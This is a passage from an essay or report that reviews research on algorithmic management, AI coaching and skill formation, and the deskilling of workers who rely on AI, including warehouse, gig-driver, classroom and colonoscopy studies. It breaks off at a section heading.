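Nadia can choose among 16 delivery orders without travelling any farther. She must turn round at the farthest address, but she can visit each of the other four on the way out or on the way back (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). She might deliver a heavy parcel early, or save a customer who comes home late for last. Her choice may still leave some customers worse off. The person 1 km away could get a parcel after 3 minutes or after 43, which hardly matters for a book but would ruin a hot meal.

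Letting couriers choose individual parcels adds more working time. If Nadia wants to visit a regular customer 1 km to the west and Tom takes her nearest eastern address in return, they work 12 percent longer. If they exchange the farthest addresses instead, they work 48 percent longer. So a platform could let couriers trade nearby parcels freely, but refuse trades that require long detours and explain why. A designer who compares only complete freedom with a fixed plan would miss these less time-consuming options.

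The total also doesn't show who bears the burden of a choice. If Nadia turns down the delivery to the fourth-floor flat, Tom has to climb the stairs. A supply-chain analyst in Lee and colleagues' interviews complained that ignoring the scheduling system "breaks everything for everyone else." The couriers could take turns choosing first, but someone would still have to decide whether that is fair to a courier with a bad knee.

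Giving couriers more choice may recover some of the efficiency it loses. Couriers who know the destination in advance should cancel less often, and those who like their route may ride faster. But Slemp and colleagues' surveys found only a weak link between supportive leadership and performance as judged by anyone but the workers themselves, so a platform would be unwise to expect happier couriers to make up for a 48 percent detour. Letting couriers choose the order of their stops is still justified without such a gain.

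### Effects on autonomy, competence and relatedness

Parent-Rocheleau, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *La gestion algorithmique de la main d'œuvre*, gathered 159 empirical publications on algorithmic management and found more evidence of harm to working life than of benefit. They included a wide range of sources, 28 of them press articles, so the count doesn't show how common the harm is. The same researchers then applied self-determination theory to the subject in *How algorithmic management influences worker motivation* (Gagné, Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues, 2022), which later researchers cite as evidence that current systems mostly damage motivation.

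According to the theory, a worker loses autonomy when the same system sets her target and prescribes how to reach it, because she has few decisions left that draw on her own knowledge. This happened to home-care nurses whose employers used software to estimate a standard time for each procedure. The software assigned them more patients a day, which left less time to talk to each one.

Relatedness declines when software replaces the person who used to assign work. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers." Workers had also used those conversations to negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace ran. If the system ranks workers and gives the best jobs to those at the top, workers also have a reason not to help each other.

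Software could strengthen or weaken Nadia's competence. It can tell her precisely and often how she is doing, which ought to help. But a system that keeps updating its criteria may make what she learned last month useless, and one that cuts work into simple pieces leaves her few problems to solve. Workers can also lose their understanding of the workplace, as happened in Amazon's warehouses. The company's software put goods on whichever shelf had room, so workers couldn't work out where anything was and had no way of finding it when the system failed.

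Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues, in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, also expect mixed effects, but they start from a different theory. In action regulation theory, good work includes the full cycle of setting a goal, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. Software that plans everything leaves the worker only part of that cycle. It can also spare her obstacles and uncertainty, such as not knowing which road is closed or whether anyone else has taken the job. Critics of algorithmic management often leave out this benefit. Röttgen and colleagues derive their predictions from theory and existing studies, without new data. The effects may also differ between workers, since a courier new to a city may welcome a route that an experienced one would resent.

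Gagné (2023), in *How and why does algorithmic management influence gig-worker motivation?*, reports a survey of more than 600 gig workers in which algorithmic management in itself had little influence on motivation, while the way companies used it had more. This supports the view that its effects depend on design. The survey covered monitoring, task and schedule assignment, performance management and pay, as well as features such as transparency and nudging. The workers rated both the system and their own motivation, so shared method variance may have affected the result. Parent-Rocheleau, Gagné and Bujold (2024), in *A self-determination theory framework to develop motivation-enhancing algorithmic management*, criticise earlier research as somewhat fatalistic and propose design features meant to satisfy workers' needs.

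Researchers studying "autonomy" on platforms also have to specify which decisions they mean. Many gig workers can choose when to log in but have little say in how they work. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digital workplaces, hypothesizes that workers will be more engaged if they control their methods and decisions as well as their schedules. It also suggests that flexible hours help only if workers can contest the system's nudges and don't depend heavily on one platform for their income. Both suggestions still need testing, but they fit Nadia's case. Being free to stop at noon helps her less if the best-paid parcels appear at one and she needs the money.

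### When workers prefer the machine

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, by Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, describes an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. It compared assignment by a person and by a machine, but concerned task lists, not the style of the messages. For 15 days, a randomly chosen half of the warehouse's pickers got their lists of products to collect from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a human distributor. In fact, the researchers used the same rule to allocate the lists in both groups.

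Workers who got their assignments from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation (0.94 to 1.02), a very large difference. They also picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently. The effects persisted after the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain them, and Bai and colleagues replicated the main results with other warehouse workers. In online experiments, Americans also considered algorithmic assignment fairer.

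Some lists involve heavier goods or longer walks. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, workers worry about whether a human manager distributes these lists fairly, even though the assignment is mostly random. The machine seems to have removed the suspicion of favouritism, but workers in both groups still had to take the list they received. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can feel better about an assignment, and work harder, with no change in their discretion.

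It is less clear that employers should copy the experiment. The workers had a false belief about how the company chose their lists. The UCLA Anderson Review describes them as "led to believe" that an algorithm set their workload. An employer could seek the same benefit honestly, by publishing the rule or letting workers watch a manager draw the lists at random. The experiment tested neither arrangement, so nobody knows whether either would work as well.

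The result may also depend on the workplace. *AI, Work & Governance*, by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment with 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers considered algorithmic managers no less fair than human ones and were no less committed under them, but their motivation and performance did not improve. One possible reason is that people on Mechanical Turk seldom meet the person who gives them work, so they have less cause to suspect favouritism.

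A system can also lose its reputation for fairness when its decisions form a visible pattern. *Judging in the dark*, a study of food-delivery riders in China, found that riders who couldn't see how the algorithm worked judged its fairness by what they could see of its allocations. Similarly, the crew member in Lee and colleagues' interviews had noticed that one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but couldn't find out. He needed to see how the system had shared out the good and bad stations over several weeks, because an explanation of one morning's assignment wouldn't have helped him.

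People may find an assignment process fair and still feel that it leaves them less freedom. In *The Two Faces of Algorithmic Management*, Bujold and Parent-Rocheleau surveyed 366 gig workers at more than one point in time. Those who reported more exposure to algorithmic management considered its procedures fairer, but also said they had less autonomy in their jobs. These two perceptions had opposite effects on their engagement. An employer who measures only perceived fairness would miss the lower autonomy and its effect on engagement.

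### Good pay and strain among gig drivers

For gig drivers, the software affects income as well as tasks. Duggan, Gruda and Ojo (2026), in *I work hard for the algorithm*, compared 6,505 reviews that US drivers posted from 2015 to 2020 on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Drivers for Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Grubhub and Postmates wrote 3,834 of the reviews, and drivers at more traditional employers, including UPS, Domino's and Walmart, wrote the other 2,671. A text-analysis program measured psychological strain by counting words such as "anxious", "tense" and "pressure".

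Overall, gig drivers used very slightly fewer words expressing strain than traditionally employed drivers did (a correlation of −.05). But after Duggan and colleagues adjusted for drivers' overall rating of the company and several other factors, gig drivers who were more satisfied with their pay expressed a little more strain. There was no reliable link between pay satisfaction and strain among traditionally employed drivers. A good work–life balance was associated with less strain among traditionally employed drivers, but with more strain among gig drivers who were satisfied with their pay.

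Duggan and colleagues suggest that gig drivers have to chase bonuses and sudden price rises to earn well, and so must obey the algorithm. They argue that platforms should make incentives transparent and give drivers more control, because higher pay rates alone may not reduce strain.

This is plausible, but the reviews are weak evidence for it. They don't measure autonomy or how closely software directed each driver. Gig drivers, unlike employees, also have no guaranteed income. The traditional group includes Amazon and UPS, which also use software to plan routes. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of unstable pay from that of an opaque algorithm.

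Adjusting for overall rating creates a further difficulty. If two drivers both give Uber three stars but one is much happier with the pay, that driver is probably less happy with something else, and may well write about it. This could make drivers who are satisfied with their pay sound more strained even if the pay system put no pressure on them. Without any adjustment, satisfaction with pay and strain were almost unrelated across the whole sample (−.02). This problem doesn't by itself explain why the link was stronger among gig drivers, so the difference is worth a better study, preferably one with records of what the software offered each driver and what happened when they declined.

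### The tasks people want to keep

An AI system that can do some of the work itself also divides tasks between itself and people. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about assigning the AI every task it does well. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations, and used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They then used patents to identify tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up, and compared these with tasks less open to AI.

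The tasks open to AI scored higher on happiness, freedom and creativity. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone, all seven differences remained except the one for creativity. So the evidence is stronger that AI may take over work people enjoy and control than that it will take over their most inventive work. The tasks less open to AI more often involved personal contact and attention to other people's emotions.

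Ranjit and colleagues review earlier studies which found that workers generally want to keep work involving judgement, coordination and other people, and are more willing to give up repetitive digital tasks. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, what people wanted depended on the AI's role. Doctors who used AI as an assistant kept the final decision and wanted to know when its advice might be unreliable. Bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions the software had made, and wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. Some also wanted a way to record circumstances the software had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster. People whose work the AI directed wanted to see how it allocated tasks, and to keep talking to managers and colleagues.

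Developers may not be trying to build the systems these workers want. Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers, who put more emphasis on making AI polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred it straightforward, tolerant and practical. The questions concerned AI that helps with tasks, and workers might want something different from an AI that assigns them. Still, a plain statement of the pay and deadline is probably more useful to a worker choosing between two jobs than a courteous message that omits them.

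A company could ask its staff which tasks they want to keep before it sets the allocation rule. A woman who handles refunds for an online shop might keep the angry customers and the doubtful cases, and hand over checking the warehouse records. That would respect her preference, but she learns to spot double payments by checking those records.

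## Coaching: help that builds skill and help that replaces practice

A support worker who leaves the warehouse records to an AI gets no practice at spotting double payments. This matters most when she is new, since an experienced colleague already has the skill and risks losing it instead. An AI coach can help a beginner without taking that practice away, but much depends on what kind of help it gives and when.

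### Why the timing of an answer matters

To learn to read a warehouse record, she has to try one, make mistakes and find out what went wrong. Trying makes her recall what she knows. A mistake exposes a gap, such as not realising that the warehouse pays some refunds itself. Correcting the mistake gives her a rule for the next record. If the coach gives her the answer before she tries, she may save five minutes but never discover the gap.

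Withholding help can also hinder learning, because a learner with no idea what to try isn't practising anything useful and may give up. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls this tension between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma, a long-standing problem in education research. It cites evidence that making learning more effortful can improve how well people remember a skill and apply it to new problems, even when they do worse at first. Good results during practice are therefore a poor guide to how much someone is learning.

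Researchers also distinguish instrumental help-seeking, in which a learner asks for just enough help to carry on alone, from executive help-seeking, in which the learner wants someone else to finish the problem or the next step. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), learners who seek executive help tend to learn less afterwards. This may be partly because people who understand least are the most likely to ask for the whole answer, so experiments that assign the kind of help at random are better evidence of how it affects learning.

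### From a full answer to a question

A coach has options besides giving or withholding the answer. For example, a customer might want $80 back for a parcel that came back to the warehouse. The record shows the return and, on a separate line, a payment to the customer's card.

| Kind of help | What the coach writes | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Decline this refund. The warehouse paid it on 5 May." | Carry out the decision |
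| Worked example | Goes through another customer's record line by line | Apply the same steps to this record |
| Explanation aimed at a likely mistake | "Many people see 'returned' and assume we still owe the money. The warehouse often pays at once, on a separate line." | Check for the payment and decide |
| Hint | "Look below the return date." | Work out what the line means |
| Question | "How could you tell whether someone has already paid this customer?" | Work out where to look and what the record means |

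The best choice depends on what she already knows. The question is useless if nobody has told her that the warehouse can pay refunds, and the worked example would waste her time if she had just overlooked a line.

Learners can benefit even from a complete solution. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an early experiment with 274 people, learners who received worked mathematics solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who had no help. This shows that a worked solution can be better than no help, but not that it is better than a hint. A coach can also ask learners to explain the steps in a solution. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved learning.

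### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

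The classes differed only in what they could use during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints, not answers. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected.

The scores below are out of 100. They add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the classes without one.

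| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent but made almost no difference to exam scores. By the usual formula, the data rule out an exam benefit of more than about two marks. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the harm, but its users solved far more practice problems than students working from their books without learning more.

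Students who had used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. An employer who asks trainees whether an AI coach is helping them learn could get an equally misleading answer.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base harmed students mainly because they used it as a crutch, letting it do their thinking for them. Its mistakes could also have misled them. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers put that question to it repeatedly, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of reasoning, by far the most common kind, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors.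 A more accurate chatbot wouldn't stop students from using it as a crutch, and might tempt them to do so more.

The trial can't isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. But if GPT Base's errors did little to lower its students' exam scores, GPT Tutor's greater accuracy probably isn't the only reason its students did better.

### Six ways to use a programming assistant

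Programmers regularly have to learn new tools in the middle of a job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

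The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They weren't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code that an AI has written. This result fits the idea that people learn by correcting mistakes, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

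Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
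| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who left the errors to the assistant were the slowest and scored the lowest. They had plenty of mistakes to learn from, but the assistant corrected them. The two highest scorers began much as the delegators did, by having the AI write the code, but then used it to check their understanding. So people can still learn after getting an early answer if they go on to work out why it is right.

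But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Curious or able programmers may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. The experiment shows that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but we can't conclude from it that someone who delegated the work would have scored 65 percent by asking about concepts instead.

Regularly getting answers may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone, though the paper warns against extending the result to every task. If a supportive style protects skill mainly by keeping people willing to practise, a coach that hands out answers could undo that benefit even if it speaks considerately.

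### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An AI that recommends a decision usually explains it by listing the reasons in its favour. But if the AI recommends against a refund that a support worker was about to approve, she wants to know why her choice was wrong. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with the one she would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people learn.

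Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Each participant decided five cases alone, then 14 with one of several kinds of AI help or with none, and then another five alone. The AI was right about 71 percent of the time. One of the fictional people was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation listed the reasons for choosing Pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, and why Pilates was better for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a statistical model of how earlier participants had decided without help.

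The table shows the share of correct answers in the final five cases, adjusted for how well people did at the start. The last column divides the groups by how much choice they felt they had.

| Help during the 14 cases | Unaided score afterwards | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Higher |
| AI's choice with ordinary explanation | 39% | Lower |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% | Higher |
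| AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own, after they had decided | 43% | Lower |
| AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice, before they decided | 47% | Higher |

People who saw the likely human choice learned more than those who got ordinary explanations, and did about as well while the AI was helping (56 versus 58 percent correct). So a coach can give its answer immediately and still build skill, at least when the explanation gives the learner something to think about. It is less certain that the benefit came from anticipating the mistake, because a random alternative worked nearly as well and the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps people learn from comparing any two reasonable options.

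People who saw contrastive explanations still accepted 58 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions, the same share as with ordinary explanations. The contrastive explanations helped people who habitually consider other points of view more than those who don't. The final test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted.

Among people who had AI help, how much they learned did not correlate with how autonomous or competent they felt. The cup-stacking experiment had a similar result for felt autonomy.

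### Which workers gain from an AI coach

Workplace studies have often measured what people produce while they are using AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues on average. In call centres and several other kinds of work, less experienced people, who have the most to learn, tend to gain the most. The 15 percent figure alone can't show whether workers learned anything. They might have picked up good answers from the assistant's suggestions, or passed the suggestions on without much thought. An outage can help distinguish these possibilities, because the same workers have to manage without the assistant.

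Shen and Tamkin describe other studies in which the benefit disappeared once people stopped using the AI. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better posts and performance reviews with AI, but that the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same among consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

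Some older AI coaches left the whole task to the worker. Weingarden (2020), in *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*, describes three field experiments by Xueming Luo and colleagues at two financial technology companies. Their AI coach analysed sales agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 429 agents to the AI or to a human coach. Middle-ranked agents benefited most from having the AI instead of a person. The lowest-ranked were overwhelmed by the amount of feedback, and the highest-ranked were the most averse to AI advice.

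Luo and colleagues then cut down the feedback for 100 low-ranked agents, whose performance improved substantially. In the last experiment, with 451 low- and high-ranked agents, human managers passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did better this way than with either the AI or a manager alone. The technology is old, but overload is probably still a problem, since a language model can easily produce more advice than a beginner can use. One comment on the support worker's most important mistake may help her more than a full review of every refund.

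### When a handbook feels freer

A conversational coach can adapt to the learner, but it also decides what she sees next. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Of 267 participants, 134 used Trucey, an AI coach that gave advice in small steps and then played the boss in a rehearsal. Another 66 used ChatGPT, and 67 read a handbook based on the same negotiation theory as Trucey.

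The handbook raised people's scores on a questionnaire about psychological empowerment by 0.26 points, compared with 0.04 for either chatbot. The questionnaire combined four subjects, and the three groups did not differ reliably on self-determination, the one closest to autonomy, so the overall gain does not show that people felt more autonomous. The handbook's clearest advantages were in how meaningful people found their work and how competent they felt. Trucey's users became slightly less afraid of negotiating, while ChatGPT's users became slightly more afraid.

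The evidence about freedom comes from separate interviews with 15 people. Six preferred the handbook because they could see everything at once and read it in their own order. One compared it to "having a printed map versus Google Maps". Some of the others felt in control with an AI as long as they could decide when to use it. One planned to start with the handbook and then rehearse with Trucey three or four times.

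The interviewees who compared all three tools always read the handbook last, after 40 minutes with the chatbots, which may have made it seem refreshingly short and familiar. The researchers also measured how prepared people felt, not how well they negotiated. Still, the complaint is understandable, because breaking advice into small steps is supposed to make it manageable but also takes away the learner's control over the pace. A coach could avoid much of this problem by giving the support worker a one-page guide to warehouse records to open whenever she likes.

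### Who should choose the level of help

A coach that withholds answers may preserve a learner's chance to practice, but it also refuses an adult something she has asked for. The refusal need not be controlling if the coach explains that she will handle these cases alone from next month, admits that hints are slower, and helps when she is stuck. But a good reason still leaves open how much she should be able to decide, and the experimental results conflict.

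Bastani and colleagues' trial supports imposing limits. Students with an unrestricted chatbot kept asking it for answers and didn't realise they were learning less. People who can't tell this are poorly placed to choose the right level of help.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected to find something similar and did not. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading alone for 10 minutes. All then took a multiple-choice test without the book or the AI. Students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 standard deviations above the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due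 to chance.

In the direct comparison, students with free access did better than those who had to wait, by 0.21 standard deviations. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066), so it is weak evidence that the delay did harm, but the experiment does not support the idea that the delay helped. Students with free access gradually increased their use of the tutor. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as they could, which Fischer and colleagues think disrupted their learning.

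Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The Berlin students had a text to understand and no exercises to hand in, so the tutor couldn't do their work for them. The Turkish students had problems to solve, and their practice scores counted towards their grades, so they had a good reason to ask for the answer even if they wanted to learn. If this is right, free access is safest when the learner gains nothing by having the AI finish the task.

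The Berlin students who knew least at the start gained the most from the tutor, as did those who were better at managing their own studying. This also complicates the common advice, given in Microsoft's (2025) review of research on generative AI and learning, not to introduce the technology before students have mastered the basics. Beginners may need explanations more than anyone, and a coach can offer those without doing their exercises.

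Making people commit to an answer first is another way to impose practice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had to decide before the AI commented learned no more than those who saw the contrastive explanation first, and they felt less autonomous and less competent. The researchers had suspected that constant criticism might make the AI seem like a micromanager. Deciding first may therefore matter less for learning than people assume, at least when the explanation is good.

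Strict limits are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. A support worker who finds the official coach too restrictive can paste the warehouse record into another chatbot, which will give her the answer but may also keep the customer's data.

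There are several compromises between free access and a ban:

- The system can make help cost something. In the puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked the AI for help more often when requests were cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. A small cost leaves the choice open, but the link with worse performance may partly reflect who needed help in the first place.
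- The learner and the system can share the decision. In one version of the physics coach in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), students named the problem that troubled them and the system chose the help. It gave hints for a single difficulty, and explanations with extra exercises when a student had several related ones.
- The coach can offer help short of an answer. One user of the coach in *HelpCoach* (2026) liked a middle ground where "I do not have to stay stuck" but could still learn. Users' own ratings of how well they regulated their learning, however, improved no more than those of the comparison group.

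For the support worker, a sensible arrangement would separate training from urgent work. On training cases, the coach would start with a hint, explain why it was doing so, and give her a fuller explanation or the answer whenever she asked. She could also choose how much help it gave at first, and change that as she improved. When a customer was waiting, the coach would give the answer at once and offer her a similar case later. Every few weeks she would do some cases without the coach and see the results, because her impression of her own progress may be wrong. None of these experiments tested the whole arrangement, but it keeps her practicing and lets her get an answer when she needs one.

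It would probably fail if the shop counted her training cases towards her bonus or timed them against experienced colleagues. Choosing hints would then lower her pay, so it would be sensible to ask for the answer, as it was for the Turkish students.

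## Overreliance and the loss of skills people already have

An experienced worker, unlike most beginners, can often tell when an AI's advice is wrong. She may still accept it because she is busy or because the AI has been right all week. If this overreliance continues for months, she may also lose the ability to do the job alone, which is called deskilling. Employers can easily confuse overreliance with deskilling because both lead to mistakes that an experienced person should have caught, but they need different measurements and remedies.

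### A hundred refunds

Suppose Ruth has handled refunds at the online shop for ten years. An AI now recommends whether to pay each one, and she makes the final decision. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Ruth accepts 95 percent of its correct recommendations and 60 percent of its wrong ones.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts | 76 correct decisions | 12 mistakes |
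| Ruth rejects | 4 mistakes | 8 correct decisions |

She decides 84 cases correctly, compared with 80 if she had accepted all the advice. Her overreliance, the share of wrong advice she accepts, is 60 percent. Her underreliance, the share of right advice she rejects, is 5 percent. The arithmetic is simple only because each refund has two possible answers, so she is always right when she rejects wrong advice.

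Comparing the two rates directly would be misleading because the AI gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice. Each percentage point of underreliance therefore loses Ruth four times as many correct decisions as a point of overreliance. If the shop bought an AI that was right in 95 of 100 cases and her rates stayed the same, she would correct two of its five mistakes but reject nearly five good recommendations. She would make about 92 correct decisions, compared with 95 if she accepted everything. A company that improves its AI may therefore need to change which cases people check, even if their skills haven't declined.

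Neither rate measures how well Ruth would do alone. She might have decided 90 cases correctly without the AI, in which case it made her less accurate, or only 70, in which case it helped. She may have made some of the same mistakes without the wrong recommendations she accepted. Her unaided score could also fall from 90 to 75 over a few years while her score with the AI stayed near 84, and nobody would notice until the system went down.

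*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes measuring skill on tasks that workers do entirely without AI. Scores from tasks where AI is available can be misleading, as the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* shows. When working alone, people who had used the AI solved 0.22 fewer items a minute than they had with it, while people who had never asked for it solved 0.15 more than they had earlier.

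### Three ways to lose a skill

The simplest way people lose skills is by practicing them less. Ruth opens fewer warehouse records and gradually forgets what the entries mean. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using, and estimates that cognitive skills fade about twice as fast as physical ones. It also cites research in which people who used satellite navigation more lost more of their spatial memory over three years. The heavier users had not started with a worse sense of direction, which makes it more likely that the navigation caused the decline. Highly trained people seem to retain their skills better. Abacus experts, for example, can still calculate without an abacus by imagining one.

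Ruth may also pay less attention. She still opens every record but skims it because she expects the AI to flag anything odd. She knows as much as before and might read carefully again on the first afternoon without the AI.

Finally, she may have fewer occasions to judge. If the AI presents a finished decision and she presses "approve", she can read the whole record without forming a view of her own. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on doctors' expertise, describes a similar shift from doing a task to monitoring it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can assess an AI properly only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. The study followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether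 their corrections made a difference. The study didn't measure skill, but reviewers who never find out whether they were right have little chance to improve their judgement.

A drop in unaided performance doesn't show which of these has happened, and this is one of the main difficulties in interpreting the best-known study of deskilling.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced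 it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average.

Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop was six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

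The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, which raised the number of colonoscopies from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this a major concern.

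Adenoma detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression toward the mean could explain the large falls at centres with high initial rates, though the doctors who found the most adenomas also had the most skill to lose.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result. The doctors found advanced adenomas no less often, but they found only about six per hundred colonoscopies, too few to reveal a moderate change.

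With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If the system helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. The doctors may have become less careful even with its help, or the patients or working conditions may have changed, which would also explain part of the fall on days without the AI.

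Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them did worse than usual on their days without it. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, gives this some support. Endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when an AI was marking it, and they may have been waiting for the marks to appear. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it matters to the hospital, which might correct a lapse of attention in a week but would have to retrain doctors who had forgotten the skill.

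*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* shows that unaided performance can fall within a quarter of an hour, too quickly for forgetting to be the cause. In its second experiment, adults first tried some easy fraction problems alone, and those who got none right were excluded from the analysis. The rest then did 11 more problems, either with GPT-5 or without it. When everyone had to work alone on the last three, those who had used the AI solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for the others. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 percent. The AI users may have been less willing to make an effort, or the others may have benefited from having just practised. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to try than Ruth or a doctor would.

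### Later studies in Norway and Japan

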